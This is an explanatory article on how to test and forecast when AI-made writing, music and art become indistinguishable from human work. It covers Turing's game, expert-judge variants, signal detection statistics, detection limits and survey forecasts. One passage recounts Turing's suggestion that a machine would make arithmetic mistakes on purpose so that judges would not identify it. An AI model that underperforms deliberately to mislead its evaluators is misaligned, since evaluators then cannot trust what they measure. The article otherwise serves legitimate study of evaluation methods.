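# Indistinguishability from human work as a milestone for AI capability

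## What does it mean to say that AI work cannot be told apart from human work?

Forecasters often measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by milestones, which are achievements, such as winning a mathematics contest or folding laundry, whose dates people try to predict. In writing, music and art, many milestones require an AI system to produce a work that people who know the field cannot tell from a human's. The idea comes from a 1950 proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing to judge a machine by whether a questioner could tell it from a person. Researchers have since extended it from conversation to poems, paintings, songs and student essays.

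In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones, including producing a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by the American pop singer Taylor Swift. It is unclear what evidence would settle a company's claim that its system had produced such a song, even though the wording of the milestone sounds exact.

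Experienced listeners already know Swift's released songs, so the AI song would have to be compared with one they haven't heard. That could be an unreleased track, which only Swift and her colleagues could supply, or a new song, if fans agreed to take the test on the morning of its release. Somebody would also have to decide whether the company may submit the best of a thousand attempts, whether "experienced" means a devoted fan or a record producer, and whether the AI song passes if 55 listeners in 100 spot it.

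For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers about the song task again in 2022 and 2023. They defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition covers when the ability exists but not how to check for it, so respondents could name a year without specifying a test. A milestone's operationalisation is the concrete test or event that decides whether the milestone has arrived. One milestone can have many operationalisations, and some are far easier to pass than others.

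### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typewritten messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The test therefore compares how often the machine misleads people with how often the man did, and the rules don't set the man's rate at 50%.

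Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast of the state of computing around 2000, but later readers turned the 70% into a pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that they often let a machine pass if no more than about two-thirds of the judges, or 70%, recognise it. This reading allowed the organisers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London to announce a pass for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced 33% of its 30 judges that it was human. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a review of how researchers test AI systems, says that such statements further damaged the test's reputation and that Turing never meant the game as a practical measure of intelligence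 up to and beyond the human level.

*Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) describes a later, stricter test in which Jones and Bergen ran Turing's game with three parties and told GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to adopt a persona. Judges picked the model as the human more often than they picked the actual human. So Turing's forecast came true under the original rules, about twenty-five years late.

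### From a conversation to a finished work

The interrogator's questions are an important part of Turing's test. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and the witness declines, saying that he never could write poetry. This doesn't give him away, since plenty of people would also decline. Later, Turing imagines a machine that does write sonnets, and has the interrogator question its choice of words. Asked whether "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. Turing compares this to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote.

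In Turing's test the judge can ask questions, but a person judging a finished work, such as a song, cannot. As early as the 1960s, the engineer A. Michael Noll asked people to tell a computer's picture from a Mondrian. Kurzweil (1990), in *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, called these narrower tests "domain-specific Turing tests" and ran one on poetry. His program read poems by Shelley, T. S. Eliot, William Carlos Williams and Kurzweil himself, modeled which words follow which, and composed new stanzas. Kurzweil mixed 16 of these with 12 stanzas by the four poets and had 16 people mark each as computer or human. The 13 adults were right 63% of the time and the three children 48%.

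Dropping the questions has a cost. Pease and Colton (2011), in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, call interaction arguably the main strength of Turing's test, because a judge who can probe learns something about how the answers come about. They suggest requests that a judge might put to a painting program and a painter alike: draw something warm, or show me your best painting and explain why you think it is good. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, sees a partial remedy in image generators that take written instructions, since a judge can now give the machine and the artist the same brief. Most tests of finished work do without even that. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meeting 24, Discussion*, the lecture notes for a 2010 course on algorithmic music, files the musical versions under "toy tests" and observes that every one carried out had reported a win for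 the computer. (The same notes give Kurzweil's overall result as 48%, which was the score of the three children.)

### Feigenbaum's expert judges

If the judge can no longer ask questions, the result depends heavily on how much the judge knows. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed using experts as judges in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), although he kept the questioning. Feigenbaum had spent much of his career on expert systems, programs that rival specialists in one narrow field. He thought that Turing's game mostly tests breadth of knowledge, and he wanted to test the quality of reasoning.

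In his version, the human player and the judge are elite scientists from the same field, both members of the US National Academies. The organisers pick three fields, for instance astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers may restrict everyone to the jargon of the field so that a poor command of ordinary English does not reveal which player is the computer. The computer succeeds if one of the three judges cannot choose reliably between it and the human.

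Much depends on what "reliably" means. Suppose each of the three judges plays a single round and has an 80% chance of spotting the machine. All three would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The machine would then have roughly an even chance of fooling at least one judge, and so of passing, even though each judge usually identifies it. Feigenbaum suggested repeating the game with different pairs of Academy members, and his rule only makes sense with many repetitions.

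He also saw that a machine could fail the test by being too good. If it reasoned better than any Academy member, it would be easy to pick out, because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had reached. Turing had noted the same problem with arithmetic, where perfect accuracy would give the machine away, and he answered that the machine would make mistakes on purpose.

### Five choices

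Testing the claim that experts cannot tell AI work from human work requires choosing the AI works, the human works, the judges, the question the judges answer, and the score that counts as a pass. Kurzweil raised most of these points in 1990, and people still argue about them.

The tester may show everything a system produced, a random sample, or only the pieces that somebody liked best. The last practice, selection, can decide the result. Gajewska describes a 2021 experiment in which Köbis and Mossink had GPT-2, an early language model, continue poems from their opening lines. They then used either a random continuation or the best one, picked by a person. Readers could not reliably tell the AI poems from human poems when a person had picked them, so that result is partly due to the person's judgment.

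The human works form the human baseline, and a poor choice can make the test too easy or too hard for the AI to pass. An AI song that holds up beside an album's weakest track may sound thin beside a hit. Judges may also recognize famous works. Kurzweil took his human stanzas partly from the best-known poems of Shelley, Eliot and Williams, including Eliot's lines about a pair of ragged claws, and a judge who remembers those lines can identify them as human from memory alone. Gajewska chose her AI images first and then looked for human paintings with similar style and content, so that judges could not identify the source from the subject alone.

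Researchers disagree about who should judge the test because they disagree about what it measures. Turing had in mind an average interrogator. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) defends that choice, arguing that the game tests whether a machine behaves like a normal human, so ordinary people's mistakes are part of the measurement. The result therefore depends on which people the tester samples, and a panel from rich Western countries would measure likeness to people from those countries. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) contain nearly the opposite proposal, which is to identify people who are good at telling machines from humans in a first phase and let only them judge in the second. People with this skill need not know the field well. Kurzweil saw no clear trend by experience with poetry or with computers, though with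 only 16 judges he was unlikely to find one. The word "experienced" in the Taylor Swift milestone rules out Turing's average person, but it does not specify whether the judge should be a fan, a producer or someone who has proven good at detecting machines.

The result also depends on what the judge is asked. A judge may be given one work at a time and answer "AI" or "human", or may be given two and say which one is the AI's. The AI work is easier to identify in a pair, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is by AI and can compare them directly. A judge who is given single works may lean towards one answer. It also matters whether judges know that some of the works are by AI, because a judge who knows this looks for flaws, as someone listening to the radio would not.

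Later readers of Turing have set pass marks ranging from 70% correct answers by the judges down to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing if half the works are by AI. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* adds that judges should never score below 50%, since it makes little sense for a machine to be more human than the humans. But 50% is not always the right reference point. In Kurzweil's test, a judge who answered "computer" all 28 times would have scored 57%, not far below the adults' 63%. A percentage alone also doesn't show how many judgments it is based on. Careful testers therefore report sensitivity (d′), which separates the ability to tell the works apart from a habit of giving one answer, and run equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

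### Four kinds of test

Different questions about AI work call for different tests. In an identification test, judges say which works are by AI and which are by people. In a blind comparison, they say which of two works is better without knowing who made either. An acceptance test checks whether a work succeeds in a real contest, exam or music chart. The Taylor Swift milestone calls for an identification test. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues also asked about a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, which calls for an acceptance test. In an agreement test, a machine grades work and passes if its scores differ from a human's no more than two humans' scores differ from each other.

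People often confuse being indistinguishable from human work with being as good as human work. The philosopher Margaret Boden proposed in 2010 that an artistic program passes the Turing test if its work is indistinguishable from a human's "and/or" if people see as much aesthetic value in it. Pease and Colton object to the "or" because it would let a program pass even when everybody can see that a machine made the work. They think this measures cultural impact and should not carry Turing's name. They do not consider work inferior because it is recognizably made by a machine. People can often tell a child's painting from an adult's, or guess a writer's nationality, without taking this as proof that the child or the foreigner is less creative.

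The same piece of work can pass one test of indistinguishability and fail another. Suppose an AI system writes a poem. A hundred readers see it in a batch of twenty poems, half of them by people, and 51 say that a person wrote it, so it passes the identification test. Another hundred read it beside a published poem on the same subject, both unsigned, and only 30 prefer it, so it loses the blind comparison. Its owner then submits it under a pen name to a magazine that prints 2% of the poems it receives, and the two editors reject it.

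These results are compatible. Readers in the identification test only had to believe that a person could have written the poem, and people write many dull poems. The rejection is weaker evidence than it looks, since the magazine also rejects nearly all human poems. An agreement test would assess the system's grading instead of its poem. The system would pass if its grades for the magazine's submissions were as close to each editor's grades as the two editors' grades were to each other, even if it could not write a publishable poem.

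Readers who cannot tell AI work from human work may still prefer one to the other. The people who could not pick out GPT-2's best poems in 2021 still slightly preferred the human poems. With newer models, readers can prefer the AI work instead. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which readers rated AI poems higher than human ones. It also found that people are more likely to believe that a human made a work if they like it. An identification test and a blind comparison will therefore often agree, but a forecaster who needs one cannot safely substitute the other.

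### Why forecasters like these milestones

Forecasters accept these complications because the alternatives are worse in some ways. To date the arrival of "good AI music", someone would first have to define good music. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that generative systems usually have no single correct output to check against, and that aesthetic judgment is subjective. An identification test avoids the need for a definition by leaving the judgment to listeners. Feigenbaum liked Turing's test because it uses "the unarticulated criteria of a human judge". The drawback is that the tester may never learn what those criteria were, such as whether the judges were responding to the melody or to a hiss in the recording.

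The tests are also easy to run. Kurzweil's had 28 stanzas and 16 participants. In 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and 11,123 people took the test, according to Chen and colleagues. By contrast, a chart position or a literary prize takes months and depends on marketing and luck.

The test compares AI work with human work, so a reader who knows nothing about computing can understand what a pass is supposed to mean far more easily than a score on a technical benchmark. The standard can shift, however, as judges learn. Listeners who have spent a year hearing AI songs probably know better what to listen for than listeners who have never heard one, so the same song could pass one year and fail the next.

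## How is "cannot be told apart" turned into a number?

Most identification tests report accuracy, the share of works that the judges label correctly. When half the works are by AI, a score near 50% often doesn't show that nobody could tell the difference, though testers usually conclude that it does. Judges with real skill can score near 50% because they nearly always answer "human", and a small test can miss a modest skill. Judges who are each only slightly better than chance can also be accurate when their answers are combined.

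### Skill and habit

Suppose a judge sees 100 human works and 100 AI works. She calls 70 of the human works and 50 of the AI works human, so she is right 120 times out of 200, or 60%. A second judge calls 95 works in each group human, so he is right 100 times, or 50%. Reporting only that 95% of the AI works passed as human would make the AI look very successful, but that figure comes entirely from the second judge's habit of calling almost everything human.

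Psychologists separate skill from habit with signal detection theory, which starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI works that the judge calls AI. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human works that the judge wrongly calls AI. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.3) is about −0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The first judge has H = 0.5 and F = 0.3, so her d′ is about 0.52. The second has 0.05 for both, so his d′ is 0. Response bias is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which is positive for a judge who leans towards "human". It is 0.26 for her and 1.64 for him.

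A third judge answers "AI" only when she is almost certain. She does so for one of the 100 human works and ten of the 100 AI works. Her accuracy is 54.5%, lower than the first judge's, but her d′ is about 1.04, twice as high. With the same skill and no lean toward either answer, she would label about 70% of the works correctly. A tester who looked only at accuracy would wrongly rank her below the first judge and might report that she was guessing.

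People often lean towards "human". *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found this tendency when people rated how likely items were to come from AI, especially social media posts. Measuring d′ and bias separately can also show whether an apparent gain in skill is real. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised on 50 AI images and only seven real ones. This might merely have taught them to answer "AI" more often, but their d′ rose by 0.36 while their bias hardly changed.

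d′ cannot be calculated for a judge who never answers "AI", because z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding half a hit and half a false alarm before calculating the rates. It also calculates d′ for each participant, because an average near chance can hide a few people who judge well.

When judges see works in pairs, bias is a preference for the first or second position. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports no such preference among people who compared human answers with those of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Their d′ values were 1.36 and 1.10 in two versions of the task. Seeing works in pairs helps a judge of modest skill only slightly. Under the usual model, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.52 labels about 60% of single works correctly and finds the AI work in about 64% of pairs.

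### Too few judgements

Suppose a panel makes 200 judgements and gets 110 right, which is 55%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 48% to 62%. The interval includes 50%, so the tester may report that the panel was "not significantly above chance", but it also includes 60%. If the panel's true accuracy is 55%, a test of this size will fail to show that it is above chance about seven times in ten.

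If a milestone counts as met whenever judges fail to beat chance by a statistically significant margin, a company has an incentive to recruit fewer judges, because that improves its odds of passing.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that there is no difference. The tester first sets a margin, such as 45% to 55%, within which accuracy would count as no better than guessing for the purpose at hand. Two tests follow, one to rule out a true accuracy of 55% or more and the other to rule out 45% or less. If both succeed, the tester concludes that the panel's accuracy lies within the margin. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside it. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

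Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If a panel gets exactly 100 of 200 judgements right, the 90% interval is about 44% to 56%, which is too wide to show equivalence within five points of 50%. If the judges really are guessing, a test needs about 860 judgements to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points, and about 5,400 to show it within two. These figures assume independent judgements. Ten people who each judge 20 works provide less information than 200 people who each judge one, because a person's answers tend to resemble one another.

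No formula determines how far above chance a judge's accuracy must be to count as telling the works apart, so a forecaster has to choose that margin in advance. For an unbiased judge, an accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, and the forecaster has to decide whether that is enough.

### Thirty recent studies

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed recent research on whether people can distinguish AI content from human content. Ramos searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2025 and 2026, then read titles and abstracts in order of relevance. Ramos stopped after 1,200 of the 22,541 results because the last 100 included nothing suitable. That left 44 studies to read in full. Ramos kept 30 and excluded the rest for reasons such as having no detection task or no usable accuracy figure. The 30 studies cover voices, images and many kinds of text,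 including restaurant reviews, radiology reports and application essays.

Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 instructors judging translations into Arabic, to 100%, for two expert poets who both picked out an AI poem. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants in total, cast doubt on whether people could beat chance. Six, with 916 participants, found that they could. The other seven had no clear conclusion.

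Ramos did not pool these results into one overall accuracy because the studies differed too much in design, materials, judges and outcomes. An average over voice clones, spinal scan reports and phishing messages would not describe any actual test. Most studies also published only a total for all their judges, so Ramos could not see how much individual judges varied.

Ramos calculated 34 accuracy estimates, including two each from four of the studies, and put a 95% interval around each estimate. Eight intervals were entirely above 50%, one was entirely below, and 25 included it. People did best with voices, where all three intervals were above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Ramos concluded that people in general do not reliably distinguish AI content better than chance.

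The intervals are a weak basis for that conclusion because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many works each rater judged. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with accuracies of 97% and 99%. With a sample size of two, the interval around 98% runs from about 33% to 100%, so this result does not count as above chance. If each rater had read 50 statements, an interval based on the 100 judgements would run from 93% to 99%. Under Ramos's method, a study whose raters average 60% needs at least 97 raters before the interval lies entirely above 50%, even if each rater judges a thousand works. Twelve of the 30 studies had 21 raters or fewer.

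So the low count for text partly reflects small panels. Twenty raters at 54% accuracy get an interval of roughly 33% to 73%, which includes 50% but also accuracies that nobody would call guessing. Basing the interval on the number of judgements instead would make it too narrow, because that ignores differences between people. A better analysis would allow for variation both between raters and between works, but it needs the individual answers, which most of the studies did not report.

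Possible bias also makes the lowest figure, the instructors' 28% chance of correctly identifying a machine translation, hard to interpret. They may have seen no difference and answered "human" most of the time, or they may have seen a difference but got the labels backwards. Only their answers about the human translations could distinguish these explanations.

Ramos acknowledges that Scopus may miss preprints and computer science conferences and that relevant studies may lie beyond the first 1,200 records. For writing that people use to judge an author's competence, such as application statements, manuscripts and essays, Ramos gives an average of 58%, weighted by sample size.

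### What a panel can do

A group of judges who are each right only 58% or 60% of the time can do much better than any one of them. If 25 judges are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time. With 101 judges it is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 55% of the time, a panel of 25 is right about 69% of the time. Pooling helps because the judges' errors partly cancel, while they all share a small tendency towards the right answer. An AI song could therefore pass as human with almost any single listener and still be identified by the majority vote of a large group.

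Independence is hard to achieve, however. Judges who all believe that machines never make spelling mistakes will all mistake the same misspelt AI text for human work. The majority's accuracy also depends on whether the judges do equally well on every work. Suppose 90% of them are right about half of the works and only 30% are right about the other half. Their average is still 60%, but the majority gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so it scores about 51%. Testers who want to know what a panel could do should therefore report accuracy for each work as well as for each judge.

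### The best any judge could do

A panel can tell two sources apart only if they differ. Statisticians measure this difference by total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 to 1. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any one event. Suppose 40% of human poems and 70% of AI poems rhyme, and the poems differ in no other way. TV is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

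The best possible accuracy on a single work, when half the works are by AI, is

1/2 + TV/2

which is 65% in the example. A judge reaches it by calling every rhyming poem AI and every other poem human, which is right for 70% of the AI poems and 60% of the human ones. In general the best rule is to choose whichever source was more likely to produce the work, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows for text.

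The formula also gives a lower bound on TV from a panel's accuracy. If a panel's true accuracy is 85%, TV must be at least 0.7. A panel that scores 50% sets no such bound, because a more skilled judge or a piece of software might find a difference that its members missed. So a pass in an identification test applies only to the judges who took part, and the tester would need another argument to extend it to all judges.

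*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived a similar limit for automatic detectors. It concerns the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives the AI text a higher score than the human text when it receives one of each. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) writes the limit as

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

so a TV of 0.3 allows at most about 0.755. Accusing students of cheating requires far more. A detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags only 1% of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89. The 2023 paper also estimated TV for the models of the time and found that it shrank as models became more advanced.

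These limits apply to one sample of a given length. If a judge receives ten poems and knows that they all come from the same source, the best rule in the rhyming example is to answer "AI" when six or more of them rhyme, which is right about 84% of the time, compared with 65% for one poem. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* proves that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate, as long as the two sources are not identical. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* gives the example of a judge who can read many posts from a Twitter account to decide whether it is a bot.

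The same thing happens within one long text, where each sentence adds a little evidence. A claim that AI writing cannot be told apart from human writing is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much text the judge may read.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, built a forecasting method on this dependence on length. Their research group, Epoch AI, calls it the Direct Approach. Its central quantity is a model's k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to tell the model reliably from a human expert. In one of their examples, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster. Since most games end well before that, the program should play at least about as well as a grandmaster.

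For text, the samples are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time. The method starts with the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that people wrote. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over many tokens, measured in nats.

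The loss has two parts:

loss = entropy + KL divergence

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which even a perfect model could not remove. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from the model's imperfect imitation. It is also the average rate at which an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each source is to write each token, gathers evidence while reading a human text.

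Suppose the divergence is 0.01 nats per token and the judge starts with even odds. Each token then raises the odds in favour of the true source by about 1% on average. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, which takes about 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens, or some 350 words. Halving the divergence doubles the length to about 920 tokens.

Real readers notice much less than an ideal judge does. Someone looking for AI images checks the hands but ignores exact pixel values. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the length an ideal judge needs by a slowdown factor, which they assume is constant. In Epoch AI's interactive version of the forecast, this factor is 53, the median guess in a poll of its staff. That raises the 460 tokens to about 24,000, more than four times the length of a typical scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens.

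To get a date, the forecaster chooses how long a text an AI system must be able to write undetected before it would transform the economy. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which it based on the length of a scientific paper. A scaling law, a formula fitted to past models that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data, then gives the computation needed to bring the divergence low enough. Trends in spending, hardware and algorithms show when somebody could afford it. With the default settings, the median year for AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI warned that these outputs were not its considered view of when such AI would arrive.

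### Assumptions and objections

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can distinguish from a competent person must itself be competent. They do not assume the reverse, since a program can play superb Go without playing like a human. Their estimate of the computation needed is therefore an upper bound, and AI could become transformative earlier by another route.

The assumption is most plausible for an ideal judge, who would catch any systematic flaw. It is less plausible for a person reading a finished paper, who cannot see whether anybody ran the experiments. A model could write a paper that convinces every reviewer and still be unable to do the research.

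The mathematics also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, roughly that its statistical patterns stay the same throughout and that one long enough text displays all of them. Barnett and Besiroglu say this is strictly false but may be a useful approximation. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) called the approach elegant but wondered whether it holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries, which are valuable partly because earlier texts did not make them likely.

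Sempere also doubted the slowdown factor. Judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it, and real judges sometimes count evidence toward the wrong side, which a constant factor can't describe. Another objection is that a model may write flawlessly for pages and then make one mistake that no person would make. The judge's confidence would barely change for a long time and then jump far past the threshold, whereas the formula assumes that it ends up only just past.

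The largest uncertainty is in the inputs. The middle 70% of Epoch AI's distribution for the slowdown factor runs from about 10 to 290, so the 460 tokens in the example could become about 4,500 to 133,000. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow this range, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure of its source. The researchers would then compare the stopping points with those of an ideal judge. The required length remains a guess for most tasks. Sempere added that the scaling law has many adjustable numbers. He had no strong opinion on whether this made the law fit past data too closely, and thought most of the uncertainty lay in whether the law would continue to hold.

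### The loss records of November 2026

For most of this time, leading laboratories kept their models' losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

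Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. Two straight lines fitted to the data show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

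This matters for the Direct Approach because the entropy of a fixed set of code does not change, so any fall in loss is an equal fall in divergence. Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, the divergence fell by about 0.23 nats per token. Divergence cannot be negative, so GPT-3.5's must have been at least 0.23. An ideal judge would therefore have needed at most about 20 tokens of human code to reach odds of 100 to 1 that GPT-3.5 had not written it.

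We can't do the same calculation for the newer model because nobody knows the entropy of the code. If it is 0.70 nats per token, the model's divergence is 0.06 and the ideal judge needs about 77 tokens. If it is 0.75, the divergence is 0.01 and the judge needs 460. We can tell from the record that the models are getting closer to human code, but not how close they are.

Even the trend is open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. It also reports researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the post calls this unlikely. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw accepts the jump but attributes it to OpenAI struggling for two years to train larger models, then applying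 two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, forecasters should not extend the steep line far into the future.

The record also covers the wrong texts and the wrong version of the models for most identification tests. It measures prediction of code, whereas the milestones concern songs, poems and essays. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Judges read what the model writes after that stage, when it may write less like a person than it did before. Loss also measures how well a model predicts human text, but how quickly a judge would recognise the model's own text depends on a different divergence. That divergence can be much larger if the model overuses a phrase that people rarely write.

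OpenAI's record supports Barnett and Besiroglu's warning that competence does not require imitation. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, despite nearly three years of progress between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that, at the same loss, reasoning models with public weights have improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall. Much of the recent progress has therefore come without closer imitation of human text, and a forecaster who waited for models to become indistinguishable would have dated these gains too late.

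## Which milestones of this kind did forecasters write, and how were they judged?

The best-known milestones of this kind come from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Thirty-two tasks appear with the same wording in all three surveys, and five of them call for a finished piece of writing, music or speech. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to:

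- write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors", for example on how whaling affected the industrial revolution
- read a passage aloud in a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener"
- produce a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift", or by another particular artist
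- compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", as a complete audio file
- write fiction, whether a novel or a short story, that could become a *New York Times* best-seller

The recording and the Taylor Swift song call for identification tests with knowledgeable judges. The essay, the Top 40 song and the best-seller call for acceptance tests, measured by a teacher's grade, a chart position or a place on a sales list. But the wording doesn't require anybody to run these tests. The researchers estimated when a leading laboratory would be able to do each task, whether or not it chose to, and the song only has to be "good enough" to chart. A company could therefore reach the Top 40 milestone without releasing a song or even building the system.

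If an AI song entered the Top 40, that would be good evidence that the task was feasible, although the chart's rules, a famous name or a large marketing budget also affect which songs get in. We would learn much less if none entered, because laboratories may not have tried.

### The dates that researchers gave

The 2016 survey covered 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Each saw only some of the tasks, so between 27 and 43 people gave dates for each of the five. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants and around 250 estimates per task.

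Each respondent linked three probabilities to three years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander instead used the median answer for when the chance would reach 50%. The table gives both dates for 2016 and Alexander's medians for 2022. For 2023, Grace and colleagues published the dates of individual tasks as a chart without numbers, so the last column gives each task's rank among that survey's 39 tasks, soonest first.

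| Milestone | Kind of test | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | 2023, place among 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | Acceptance | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2nd |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | Identification | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 6th |
| Song like a new one by Taylor Swift | Identification | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | 11th |
| Top 40 song | Acceptance | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | 20th |
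| *New York Times* best-seller | Acceptance | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | 26th |

The median date for the best-seller moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2022, while those for the other four milestones moved one to three years later. In 2023, respondents gave all five at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. That survey took place a year after ChatGPT's release, and its dates for the 32 tasks shared with the 2022 survey were one year earlier on average. Even so, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had later dates than the 2016 respondents had given them.

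### One question asked in two ways

Grace and colleagues asked every question about dates in two forms. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with a settled view would give matching answers to both.

Forecasts for the Top 40 song differed between respondents who supplied years and those who supplied probabilities, although both groups had read the same description of the song. According to *Automation of music production* (2017), a summary by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance at ten years and a 90% chance at twenty. Those who supplied probabilities gave 27.5% within ten years and 50% within twenty. The 50% date was therefore 2026 for the first group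 and 2036 for the second.

Asking for probabilities doesn't always produce later forecasts than asking for years. Respondents who gave years for the Taylor Swift song again put even odds at ten years, but those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 60%. The research organisation Rethink Priorities compared the two question forms for ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

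Grace (2017), in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, reported that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not to be automated within ten years, depending on the form of the question. She concluded that the guesses were "not super reliable" but probably better than nothing. The 2016 paper averages the two forms because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance about which is more accurate.

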